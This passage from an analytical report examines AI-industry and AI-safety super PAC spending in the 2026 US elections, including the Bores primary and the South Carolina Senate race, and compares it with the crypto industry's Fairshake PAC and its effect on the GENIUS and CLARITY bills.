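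The wealthy may still have influence despite this finding. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts it with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups affect which policies the government adopts. Both can be true, because a few established groups may get their way even if total spending on each side makes no difference. A review from the Cato Institute notes that money also buys a place in the debate, while issues that matter to poor people seldom reach Congress. A random sample of the issues lobbyists work on will miss proposals that nobody dared to make.

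Existing policy also reflects earlier fights. A rich industry that won favorable rules thirty years ago now needs only to defend them, and a study of current campaigns will find that its money changes nothing. AI developers also have the advantage of defending existing federal policy, but they did not have to win it first, because most of the federal rules that would bind them do not exist yet.

That advantage disappears when the industry wants something new. When companies ask Congress to override state laws, they are the ones seeking change, and defenders of those laws can win by delay. Inertia also works against the industry in states that have already passed strict AI laws, even though it protects light regulation in Washington.

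### Issues that voters do not follow

Party control may also matter little because neither party is paying attention. In his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect jobs and the control of large companies, but voters rarely notice them, so parties had little to gain from fighting over them. Managers' organizations generally got what they wanted.

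Culpepper attributed this success mainly to managers' capacity for lobbying and politicians' deference to their expertise, rather than to campaign donations. When the public pays attention, as it did to executive pay, politicians have a reason to overrule managers. An AI company's engineers may have a similar advantage over a congressional staff member who has to define a "frontier model" in a bill, even if the company gives nothing to either party.

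Earlier studies disagreed about whether contributions affect Congress, and Christopher Witko suspected that those studies had mixed different kinds of issue. In a 2006 article on PACs, he found that contributions influenced votes on issues that were neither visible nor partisan. On visible, partisan issues, members risk more by voting against their party or their voters, but contributions could still affect how active they were in committee.

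When few voters follow an issue, companies have an advantage even without donating, and donations are also more effective. So if AI rules stay light while few voters care about AI, researchers can't attribute that to donations without comparing politicians who were exposed to the money with those who were not.

A better test is whether light-touch policy weakens as voters pay more attention to AI, as it should under Culpepper's account. If the policy survives and the parties still agree on it, inertia or donor influence is a more likely explanation. But heavy election spending can itself draw attention to an issue, so an industry that buys ads about AI may lose the advantage of being ignored. Super PACs can avoid this by running ads about other subjects, such as immigration or health care, while still rewarding candidates for their views on AI.

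### Why a year without an AI law proves little

Because most bills fail anyway, the failure of a strict AI bill can only slightly raise anyone's confidence that donations worked. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that hedged giving protects the industry and that it does nothing. Let the chance that Congress passes no strict AI law in a given period be 98% if hedged giving works and 90% if it does nothing. After a period with no law, the reader should update as follows:

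chance that hedging works = (0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 52%

The table adds a case in which the majority party makes the bill a top priority. The 50% in that case is close to the failure rate Curry and Lee found for such priorities. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Type of bill | Chance of no law if hedging works | Chance of no law if it does nothing | Belief that hedging works after no law | Belief that hedging works after a law |
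|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI bill | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| Majority party's top priority | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |

Passing a strict law would be much stronger evidence than failing to pass one. Failure is also more informative when the majority made a serious attempt. For an ordinary bill, five periods in a row without a strict law would raise the reader's belief to about 60%, but only if the periods were independent tests. They are not, because the same Senate rules and crowded calendar apply each time.

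The absence of a law is even weaker evidence that donations work if President Trump would veto any strict AI bill, because the chance of no law in 2027 and 2028 would then be close to 100% with or without donations. Congress's actions before a veto are better evidence. If Democratic chairs hold hearings and report a strict bill to the floor, and their chamber passes it, that would suggest the industry's donations had little influence.

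### Evidence that would tell donors from inertia

Inertia, low salience and donor influence all predict that Congress will usually pass no AI law. They differ on other events.

| What researchers could observe | If inertia explains light rules | If low salience explains them | If donor influence explains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress considers overriding state AI laws | The attempt usually fails | It may pass if few voters notice | It gains votes among politicians exposed to AI money |
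| A state already has a strict AI law | The law stays | Companies weaken it quietly | Companies weaken it, especially where they have spent or could spend |
| Voters start to care about AI | Little changes at first | Rules tighten and the parties compete | Exposed politicians resist longer than similar colleagues |
| Technology bills that no large donor opposes | They fail about as often as AI bills | They fail about as often if equally obscure | They pass more often than AI bills |

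If Congress passed a preemption law, that would be stronger evidence of donor influence than years of inaction, because inertia cannot explain a change in the industry's favor. It would not be conclusive, since a president and a majority might want preemption for their own reasons, such as competition with China. Researchers would need to check whether Democrats who received AI money, or feared it would be spent against them, supported the law more than other Democrats with similar views and districts. The text of the bill would matter too, because companies can win an exemption or a narrower definition even in a law they oppose.

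States are the best place to measure how industry money affects the gap between the parties, because one party often controls a whole state government and there are many more laws to compare. If 50% of Democratic-run states and 20% of Republican-run states adopted some duty on AI developers, for example, the gap would be 30 points. If the gap is 10 points where the industry network was active and 30 points elsewhere, donors may have narrowed it. A gap of 10 points everywhere would probably mean the parties already agreed, and a gap of 30 points everywhere would mean the money has not made regulation less sensitive to party control.

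Even this comparison can mislead, because donors choose where to spend. A network that spends mostly in states where strict bills are most likely to pass could block several of them and still appear to have failed, because those states would still end up with more AI laws than the ones it ignored. Researchers would therefore have to compare states that looked equally likely to regulate before the donations began, and record when each bill changed and which legislators changed it.

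## Where AI money went in the 2026 election cycle

In 2026, AI donors on both sides of the regulation debate funded both parties. The industry network spent $37.6 million supporting and opposing congressional candidates, and nearly two-thirds of the supporting money went to Republicans. The safety network spent $26.4 million, more than half of it on one Democrat who lost his primary. The industry network put its largest sums into two races it could easily have lost, which suggests it wanted more than friends in power.

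Most of these figures come from two trackers built on FEC filings. The writer Molly White runs Tech Influence Watch through her newsletter, Citation Needed, and Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, runs the other. Transformer's tracker counts spending for or against candidates, transfers between PACs, and donations from employees of large AI companies (*About This Tracker*). Neither tracker can capture everything a nonprofit spends. If a nonprofit runs an ad that praises or criticizes a candidate's record on AI but avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it reports only its total income to the tax authorities, once a year (NOTUS, 2026).

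### The industry network

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and grew into four super PACs and a nonprofit. Donors give to the lead committee, which passes the money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The lead committee itself had bought no candidate ads by June 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. A fourth committee, Building the Future, started advertising in mid-October for candidates who favor data centers. The nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on AI policy. In early December, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* listed spending of $18.7 million by Think Big, $16.3 million by American Mission and $2.5 million by Building the Future.

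Four people gave $75 million of the roughly $75.9 million that the network's super PACs received from outside donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The investor Ronald Conway gave $500,000, a company belonging to the investor Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

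The filings show who funded Leading the Future and which candidate an ad supported, but not which firm made the ad. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had sent more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg. By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

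The network also works in state politics. In the first quarter of 2026 it sent $3 million to a Florida committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for Florida governor, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### Meta, the president's allies and direct gifts

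Meta built its own committees. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills and supports both parties. It then committed $65 million to two more, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Another Meta PAC supports candidates in California. These figures are commitments. Actual spending is harder to find because state races fall outside the federal filings. By mid-August, AI groups had put more than $20 million into state races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

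Gifts that benefit President Trump are the clearest exception to two-party giving. By July, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* had counted more than $207 million from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients. It listed $42 million of that under Trump, more than any other politician had received. Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, so the donors cannot have been trying to help him win a seat. They were giving to the person who runs the agencies, signs the executive orders and holds the veto, which is how donors seeking access behave. The $42 million is also more than the industry network spent on all congressional races.

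Innovation Council Action ties AI money to the president more openly. Taylor Budowich founded the group, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, champions it. It planned to spend more than $100 million, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*, and it built a scorecard that ranks lawmakers by their support for Trump's AI agenda. As a nonprofit, it has lighter filing requirements than a super PAC, so federal records are a poor guide to how much of the $100 million it spent. Democrats have little to gain from a high score, so the scorecard mainly puts pressure on Republicans who want strict AI rules.

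Company PACs and executives also give directly to candidates. Citation Needed found that Palantir, Microsoft, Anduril and one other company, or their executives, gave Senator Lindsey Graham $51,500. These sums are small next to super PAC money. In three safe seats that White tracked on election night in *Election results*, the winning incumbents received $5 to $9 in super PAC support for every dollar given directly, counting crypto and AI donors together. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, received $2.8 million in super PAC support and about $327,000 directly.

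### The safety network

Public First set up the same structure as its rival. Its lead super PAC, also called Public First, works alongside the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and the Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. According to Citation Needed, former Democratic representative Brad Carson leads the Democratic arm and former Republican representative Chris Stewart leads the Republican one. All three super PACs are affiliated with a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

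Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026, on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections, and had given nothing more by the end of June. The condition restricts the nonprofit less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for research, staff and issue ads and spend other donors' money on elections. Those donors are unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated in the spring that at least $5.5 million of the nonprofit's money came from donors it had not named.

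The share of money from unnamed donors grew a great deal after that. Transformer's *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* list receipts through September. Excluding transfers among them, the three groups took in about $29.7 million, at least $24.3 million of it from the nonprofit. The safety network campaigns for transparency, yet more than four-fifths of its election money has no publicly named donor, while about 99% of the money in the industry network's super PACs is traceable to four people.

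Public First's named donors are mostly Anthropic staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, the researcher Peter Lofgren gave almost as much, and the alignment lead Jan Leike gave $400,000. Critics quoted by Citation Needed's tracker suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business.

But some of the money came from people at companies on the other side of the fight. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000, and an employee of Meta's AI lab gave $50,000 to each of the party arms. An OpenAI employee gave $5,000, while OpenAI's president was among the industry network's largest donors. AI donors are therefore not one bloc, even within a single company, so politicians need to know who is giving the "AI money" they hear is coming.

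Smaller groups joined both sides. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with money from tech workers, wants stronger AI rules and workers' rights. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, concentrates on AI regulation. The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans.

### Why the published totals disagree

Published totals for AI money range from $44 million to $250 million because they cover different dates, groups and stages of the election. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) counted the two main networks through the end of June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), in The Intercept, separated primaries from the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) counted every AI super PAC, and *Crypto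 and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also counted crypto.

| Figure | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125M raised | End of 2025 | Leading the Future's own total, including nonprofits | NOTUS |
| $50.3M raised | End of 2025 | The lead super PAC alone, from its filing | NOTUS |
| $44M spent | End of June | Both networks, on 40 House and Senate candidates | CNBC |
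| $207M given | July | AI industry gifts to every kind of federal recipient | Citation Needed |
| $55.5M spent | Mid-August | All AI-focused PACs, federal races | Chenoweth |
| $50.7M spent | Late October | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79M spent | Election week | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $250M spent | Election week | Crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
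| $64.0M spent | Early December | Both networks, primaries and general election | Sum of the two trackers |

The $15 million difference between $64.0 million and $79 million is mostly spending by AI groups outside the two networks. Crypto accounts for most of the $250 million.

In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but filings showed that its lead super PAC had raised about $75.5 million. Some of the difference may be money held by the nonprofit, and some may be unpaid pledges. At the end of 2025, the network claimed $70 million in cash, while its three super PACs at the time reported $49.7 million. The remaining $20 million or so was held elsewhere, possibly by the nonprofits.

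In early December, Citation Needed's tracker put the industry super PACs' combined receipts at $80.8 million, compared with $75.8 million in a July version, *Networks*. The extra $5 million is probably a transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big that the tracker counted twice, because Think Big's filings to mid-October show only one outside donor, Conway.

### How each network divided its money between the parties

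The table covers all direct spending for or against candidates up to early December, in rounded figures.

| | Industry network | Safety network |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6M (28%) | $17.9M (68%) |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8M (50%) | $7.0M (27%) |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2M (22%) | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $1.4M (5%) |
| Total | $37.6M | $26.4M |

Almost all of the apparent partisan difference between the two AI networks comes from one race. With that race included, the safety network, which wants strict AI rules, seems to lean heavily Democratic, and the industry network, which wants light ones, seems to lean Republican. Both networks spent more on Alex Bores, a Democrat running in Manhattan, than on any other candidate, the safety network for him and the industry network against him. Excluding him, the safety network gave 71% of the money it spent supporting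 candidates to Republicans, compared with 64% for the industry network.

Each network could also be more one-sided locally than its national totals suggest. By April, the industry network had supported only Republicans in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), although it had promised to back allies in both parties.

The industry network shifted its spending further toward Republicans as the election approached. By July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. From then until early December it spent another $9.5 million supporting Republicans and $3.4 million supporting Democrats. Even without the roughly $4 million that went to one Republican Senate candidate, the new spending favored Republicans. Democrats won both chambers, so a donor trying to back the next majority would have shifted toward them.

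The industry network spent nothing against any Republican. If it judged candidates only by their views on AI, it should have found at least one Republican to oppose, since the safety network found Republicans to support in eight races. It may have left opposing Republicans to Innovation Council Action, or it may not have wanted to anger a president whose support it needs.

### The New York 12th District primary

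Representative Jerry Nadler's retirement opened a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so the June primary would in practice choose his successor. Bores, a state Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. Leading the Future opposed his original bill and then accepted a weaker version that became law, but it still called his views extreme, according to Newsday. The group made him its first Democratic target.

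Think Big's ads against Bores left out AI. By January, it was running its second ad, which attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and linked him to deportations (City & State, 2026). Palantir had a contract with the federal immigration agency while Bores was at the company. Bores answered that he had never worked on that contract and had left Palantir because of it. Attacking him over immigration was likely to hurt him more with Manhattan Democrats than attacking him over AI safety, since many of them would have counted his position on AI safety in his favor.

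The industry network began spending before the safety network did. By mid-February, it had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, while the safety network had committed $450,000 to help him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By April, the industry network had spent more than $2.4 million against him (Shaw, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*). The safety network's spending had barely increased by the end of March, but it then spent about $14.6 million in under three months.

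| Money in the race | Amount | Who spent it |
|---|---|---|
| Against Bores | $8.2M | Think Big |
| For Bores | $15.0M | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| For Bores, all AI groups | Nearly $19M | Three PACs, including Jobs and Democracy |
| For Micah Lasher | $10M | Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor |

The two networks spent about $23.2 million combined, according to these figures. The Intercept put their total at $21.3 million, and neither it nor the trackers explain the difference.

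Bores's backers became a campaign issue. In a June debate Lasher, another state Assembly member, suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology interests behind him (Fortune (2026)). Other rivals repeated Leading the Future's line that he was a tool of OpenAI's competitor. In the formal models, money spent for a candidate helps that candidate, but the $15 million spent to help Bores also gave his opponents a reason to call him bought.

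Lasher won on June 23 and Bores finished second. The industry network, which had spent $8.2 million, could claim to have beaten the author of a major AI law. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and made broadly similar promises, so the seat did not go to someone who wanted light rules. Unlike Bores, Lasher had no record of writing a law the industry disliked.

The ads may not have decided the race. Fortune (2026) noted that Lasher was the favorite before the vote and had $10 million in backing from Bloomberg. Groups supporting Bores also outspent the industry network by more than two to one, but he still lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ..."

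The race showed both sides what it costs to fight over one seat. A state legislator considering an AI bill could read it as a warning that $8 million of attack ads may follow, or as a promise of $19 million in support. White told Michigan Public before the vote that a win in one race can serve as a threat to candidates elsewhere. How threatening Bores's loss seems depends on whether other politicians attribute it to the ads, and a wealthy ex-mayor's support for his rival gives them another explanation.

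### South Carolina and the November record

The industry network spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. American Mission first spent about $374,000 supporting Lindsey Graham, then backed Darline Graham in the Republican runoff. Building the Future began supporting her in the autumn. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, campaigned against this support with the slogan "Data Center Darline" and won.

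White's results, published the morning after the vote, put this spending at $4.1 million. The total was $4.8 million in Stan's report a day later and $5.2 million in the tracker in early December. The later counts are higher probably because of late filings. All three include money from both the runoff and the general election.

Graham's defeat was part of a wider pattern, which the table sets out for the AI money in races that White followed.

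| Race | What AI groups did | Outcome for them |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Industry network backed Graham (R), $5.2M | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future backed Mike Rogers (R), just over $1M | Lost |
| Maine Senate | The same group backed Susan Collins (R), $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | The same group backed Ashley Hinson (R), $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI money backed Roger Marshall (R), $81,000 | Lost |
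| Alabama 2nd District | Safety network backed Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, $960,000 | Lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st District | Industry network backed Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, $509,000; Guardrails Alliance opposed her later, $612,000 | Industry lost, Guardrails Alliance won |
| Colorado 8th District | Safety network opposed Gabe Evans (R), $600,000; You Can Push Back had helped the Democrat, Manny Rutinel, in his primary, $977,000 | Won |
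| Nebraska Senate | Safety network backed Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, $263,000 | Won |

Almost every losing candidate backed by AI money was a Republican, whichever side spent it. The safety network lost when it backed a Republican in Alabama and won when it opposed one in Colorado. A good year for Democrats explains these results at least as well as public anger at AI does. Anger probably played some part, since voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that this opposition played a role in several key races.

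The primaries had gone much better for the industry. Shaw reported that by April its groups had won nearly every race they entered. Many of these wins meant little, because spending on a sure winner raises a network's win rate without showing that the network can change a result, though it may still buy gratitude. In Texas, American Mission spent about $748,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, two Republicans with Trump's endorsement. Both avoided a runoff by winning more than half the vote, which Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* takes as proof that their races were never close.

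By October, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

### Safe seats and contested seats

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, while White found that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI super PAC money had gone to competitive races. The two figures measure different spending. Sledge's covers only AI groups, counts primaries in the total, and stops in late October. White's covers the whole $250 million that crypto and AI super PACs spent, including crypto's $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, which was about ten times what the two AI networks put into contested general elections.

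The split below covers spending up to early December. The second row covers the South Carolina Senate race and the House races in Montana's 1st District and Colorado's 8th. American Mission spent about $590,000 in the Montana race.

| Kind of race | Industry network | Safety network |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District primary | $8.2M (22%) | $15.0M (57%) |
| Contested general elections | $5.8M (15%) | $0.6M (2%) |
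| Other primaries and safe seats | $23.6M (63%) | $10.7M (41%) |

By this count, about 10% of the two networks' combined money went to contested general elections. That is double Sledge's share because the industry spent more on Graham in the last week and because some of her money belongs to the runoff. Both figures are low given how much the donors had left. At the end of October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million. Its final general election total was about $10 million.

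According to The Intercept, the industry learned how unpopular AI had become and stepped back from races where its support might do harm. Advocacy groups had written to Democrats in the spring, urging them to refuse Leading the Future's help. But even if AI were popular, the network would have had less reason to spend late, because primaries settle most House seats and it had already helped choose the nominees.

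### Which kind of donor the spending resembles

The industry network's support for Democrats looks most like access-seeking. Think Big backed 16 Democrats, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Eleven were sitting House members, who received $5.9 million of the $10.6 million total for the group. The rest went to five candidates who did not hold the seats they were running for, such as Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that AI PACs usually support incumbents, who usually win. No two of the largest recipients on either side were running against each other, as the formal models predict for any donor.

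Its spending on Republicans fits that description less well. Its largest sums in contested general elections went to two Republicans, Graham and Aaron Flint in Montana. Brunell found a similar pattern in business PACs. A donor seeking access would not have spent $5.2 million against Andrews, who won the South Carolina Senate seat. Andrews joins the new majority with no obligation to the industry, having won votes by attacking its money.

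The network most resembles a donor who wants light AI rules from either party but prefers to get them from Republicans. A donor who only wanted Republicans to keep Congress would not have given Democrats $10.6 million, and would have spent much more on the seats that decided control. The network's backers spent at most $42 million on Trump, which would fit this pattern. That figure is an upper limit because the tracker's total also covers AI donors who gave nothing to Leading the Future.

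The threat to fund an opponent is harder to test, because a threat that works leaves no record of spending. Some evidence suggests the network used such threats. It spent all its opposition money, $8.2 million, against one well-known author of an AI law, and it kept a large reserve for the rest of the year. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts a shift toward threats when a donor's cause becomes unpopular. But a network that had become reluctant to spend would also have kept its money, and the filings would look the same. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to find candidates who softened their views on AI after June and whose change has no other explanation.

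In New York, the safety network answered with a promise to match spending, which weakens such a threat, and then spent more than Leading the Future did. It can't do that often, because the Bores race took 57% of everything it spent and its three super PACs had $1.8 million left at the end of September. Leading the Future still holds about $20 million, enough to pay for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Whether anyone would match that spending depends on how much money Public First Action has left, which it has not disclosed.

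## The crypto industry's bipartisan spending and what it won

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the founders of Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The two networks share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and both rely on money from Andreessen Horowitz or its founders. Fairshake has already operated through two election cycles and the votes on two major bills. Congress passed the first bill in 2025 with votes from both parties. The second failed on the Senate floor in September 2026 with no Democratic votes, and in November the candidate Fairshake most wanted to stop won a Senate seat.

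### Small sums for friends, large sums against critics

Fairshake's chief backers are Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple, according to Lang and Price (2026) in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. FinTech Weekly explains that Fairshake has one affiliate for Republicans, Defend American Jobs, and one for Democrats, Protect Progress.

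In 2024 Fairshake spread money widely among likely winners. It supported 53 members of the Congress that took office in January 2025, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Cash Fueled 53 Members of the Next U.S. Congress* (2024). Powerful House Financial Services Committee members in both parties received up to $2 million each, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat in a close Senate race in Michigan, received $10 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto builds 2026 war chest to protect foothold in Congress*. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat running for the Senate in Arizona, also received $10 million, which paid for ads about his military service and support for border enforcement, according to a report carried by Magzter.

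Fairshake saved its attacks for a few critics. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat, in California's Senate primary. Porter lost and blamed billionaires' spending, and a crypto super PAC responded by thanking her for the credit, Fortune (2024) reported. The biggest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Crypto PACs spent $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. After Brown lost, Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate because of its efforts.

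That claim is doubtful, because Donald Trump carried Ohio by a wide margin the same day. But other politicians only had to believe it for the threat to work. Moreno's win also had a direct effect, because he joined the Banking Committee and helped write the draft of the industry's second bill, according to White. Fairshake tried to remove the committee's sitting chair, whom an access-seeking donor would have funded, but it behaved much more like an access-seeking donor toward everyone else.

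### The law that both parties passed

The GENIUS Act sets federal rules for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back them fully with dollars or other low-risk assets. In May 2025 a group of Senate Democrats who had supported the bill blocked it, and it passed only after new negotiations. Senator Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, said the negotiations had produced "many, many changes," according to Fortune (2025).

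The table shows how the parties voted on GENIUS and on the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto market structure. The House figures come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 17, 2025* (2025), and the Senate vote on GENIUS comes from NOTUS's *The Senate Passes Its Landmark Cryptocurrency Bill*.

| Vote | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Result |
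|---|---|---|---|
| GENIUS, Senate, June 2025 | 50 | 18 | Passed 68–30 |
| GENIUS, House, July 2025 | 206 of 218 | 102 of 212 | Passed 308–122 |
| CLARITY, House, July 2025 | 216 of 216 | 78 of 212 | Passed 294–134 |
| CLARITY, Senate Banking Committee, May 2026 | 13 of 13 | 2 of 11 | Advanced |
| CLARITY, Senate, September 2026 | 49 of 53 | None | Blocked 49–50 |

Many Democrats had backed the industry before Brown's defeat. In May 2024 the Senate voted 60–38 to overturn an accounting rule that made it costly for banks to hold crypto for customers, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, voted yes, according to Fortune (2024). Republicans held 49 seats, so at least 11 votes came from the Democratic side. That month the House passed an earlier market-structure bill 279–136, which required at least 60 Democratic votes. CLARITY won 78 Democratic votes a year later, a gain of at most 18. Fairshake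 was already spending heavily in early 2024, so its money may have influenced the earlier votes, but fear of a defeat like Brown's could not have, because he had not yet lost.

### Did Democrats with crypto money vote differently?

Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, compared the votes of 212 House Democrats on the two bills with the crypto money each member received from the 2022 election cycle to July 2025. They counted gifts to a member's own committees and spending on ads supporting the member, minus spending on ads against the member.

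Their model controls for two measures of the member's ideology, the share of district households earning over $200,000, and the share of residents who are Hispanic. They also tested the district's presidential vote, the member's age and margin of victory, and differences between states, none of which mattered.

Each extra $1,000 was associated with a 0.2% rise in the odds of voting for GENIUS. The table uses the example of a Democrat who, without any crypto money, would have had a 48% chance of voting for GENIUS and a 37% chance of voting for CLARITY, matching the shares of House Democrats who voted for each bill. The rest of the table follows from the study's rounded estimates, so the last row is rough.

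| Crypto money received | Chance of voting for GENIUS | Chance of voting for CLARITY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 37% |
| $10,000 | 49% | 37% |
| $100,000 | 53% | 39% |
| $1 million | 87% | 61% |

The estimate for CLARITY narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ideology mattered more than most donations. For a Democrat, being 0.1 further right on an ideology scale from −1 to 1 raised the odds of voting for GENIUS about as much as $500,000 of crypto money.

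More than half of House Democrats had received less than $10,000, and 80% less than $100,000. Money could therefore have made a large difference to only about 42 members. If all of them had voted no, GENIUS would still have passed the House 266–164, and CLARITY had enough Republican votes to pass without any Democrats. The industry needed Democrats most in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. Ferguson and colleagues say the Senate is too small for this kind of analysis.

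The study does not control for what members thought of crypto before the money arrived, so donors may have picked Democrats who already agreed with them. It also barely tests the effect of threats, because only one sitting House Democrat had won despite crypto attack ads.

An earlier study by the same team comes closer to showing cause and effect. It followed Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 and later had chances to weaken them. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with a 13.9% increase in the odds of switching to vote for weakening the reforms. A similar test for crypto would follow the Democrats who opposed the 2024 market-structure bill and see which of them supported CLARITY.

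### How the second bill failed

CLARITY would divide oversight of crypto between the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of the control. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains that critics saw this as a way to avoid strict supervision. Senate Democrats also wanted a clause barring the president, his family and his associates from profiting from crypto businesses, according to Fortune (2026).

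Fairshake kept its funds in public view while Congress considered the bill. The day before a Senate Agriculture Committee vote in January 2026, it announced that it had $193 million. The committee advanced the bill without Democratic support. In May Fairshake still had $165 million and would not say whether it would oppose Brown, who was running for JD Vance's former Senate seat in Ohio. Its silence infuriated Republicans, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Holding money that it might still spend against a candidate closely resembles the threat in Chamon and Kaplan's model.

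NOTUS's *Cryptocurrency Industry Courts Democrats by Pouring Millions Into Elections* reported that two Democrats, Alsobrooks and Gallego, supported CLARITY in the Banking Committee in May. On September 15, a vote to advance it in the full Senate failed 49–50, and every Democrat who voted was opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Davis-Diver (2026) writes in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the industry had regularly threatened to repeat what it did in Ohio. Even Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat seeking re-election in a competitive state, voted no.

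Four Republicans voted no as well. Three, including Susan Collins of Maine, were worried about lending by community banks, and Thom Tillis switched his vote to no for procedural reasons. Counting Tillis, the bill had 50 supporters and needed ten more. Eighteen Democrats had voted for GENIUS.

Days later Fairshake confirmed a $30 million campaign against Brown, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe after suffering bruising Senate* (2026). Brown was not in the Senate and had not voted on the bill. Fairshake could not afford to punish dozens of senators, most of whom were not up for election. White lists four competitive general elections in which Fairshake spent, and Ossoff's is not among them. So Fairshake apparently spared Ossoff, the most exposed Democrat to vote no, and spent against a critic it would have targeted whatever the Senate did.

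### Ohio again, and the rest of 2026

Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024 after the industry spent $40 million against him, but he won in 2026 even though it spent $64 million to keep him out. Crypto spending therefore predicts the two results poorly. The national mood predicts them better, since Republicans had a good year in 2024 and Democrats had one in 2026.

All crypto super PACs together spent more than $170 million of a reserve of roughly $260 million, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Fairshake said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separates the races by how competitive they were:

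| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 |

About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to support losing candidates. It can still report a 92% success rate because it was very unlikely to lose four-fifths of its races. Lang and Price count 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats among the House candidates it supported.

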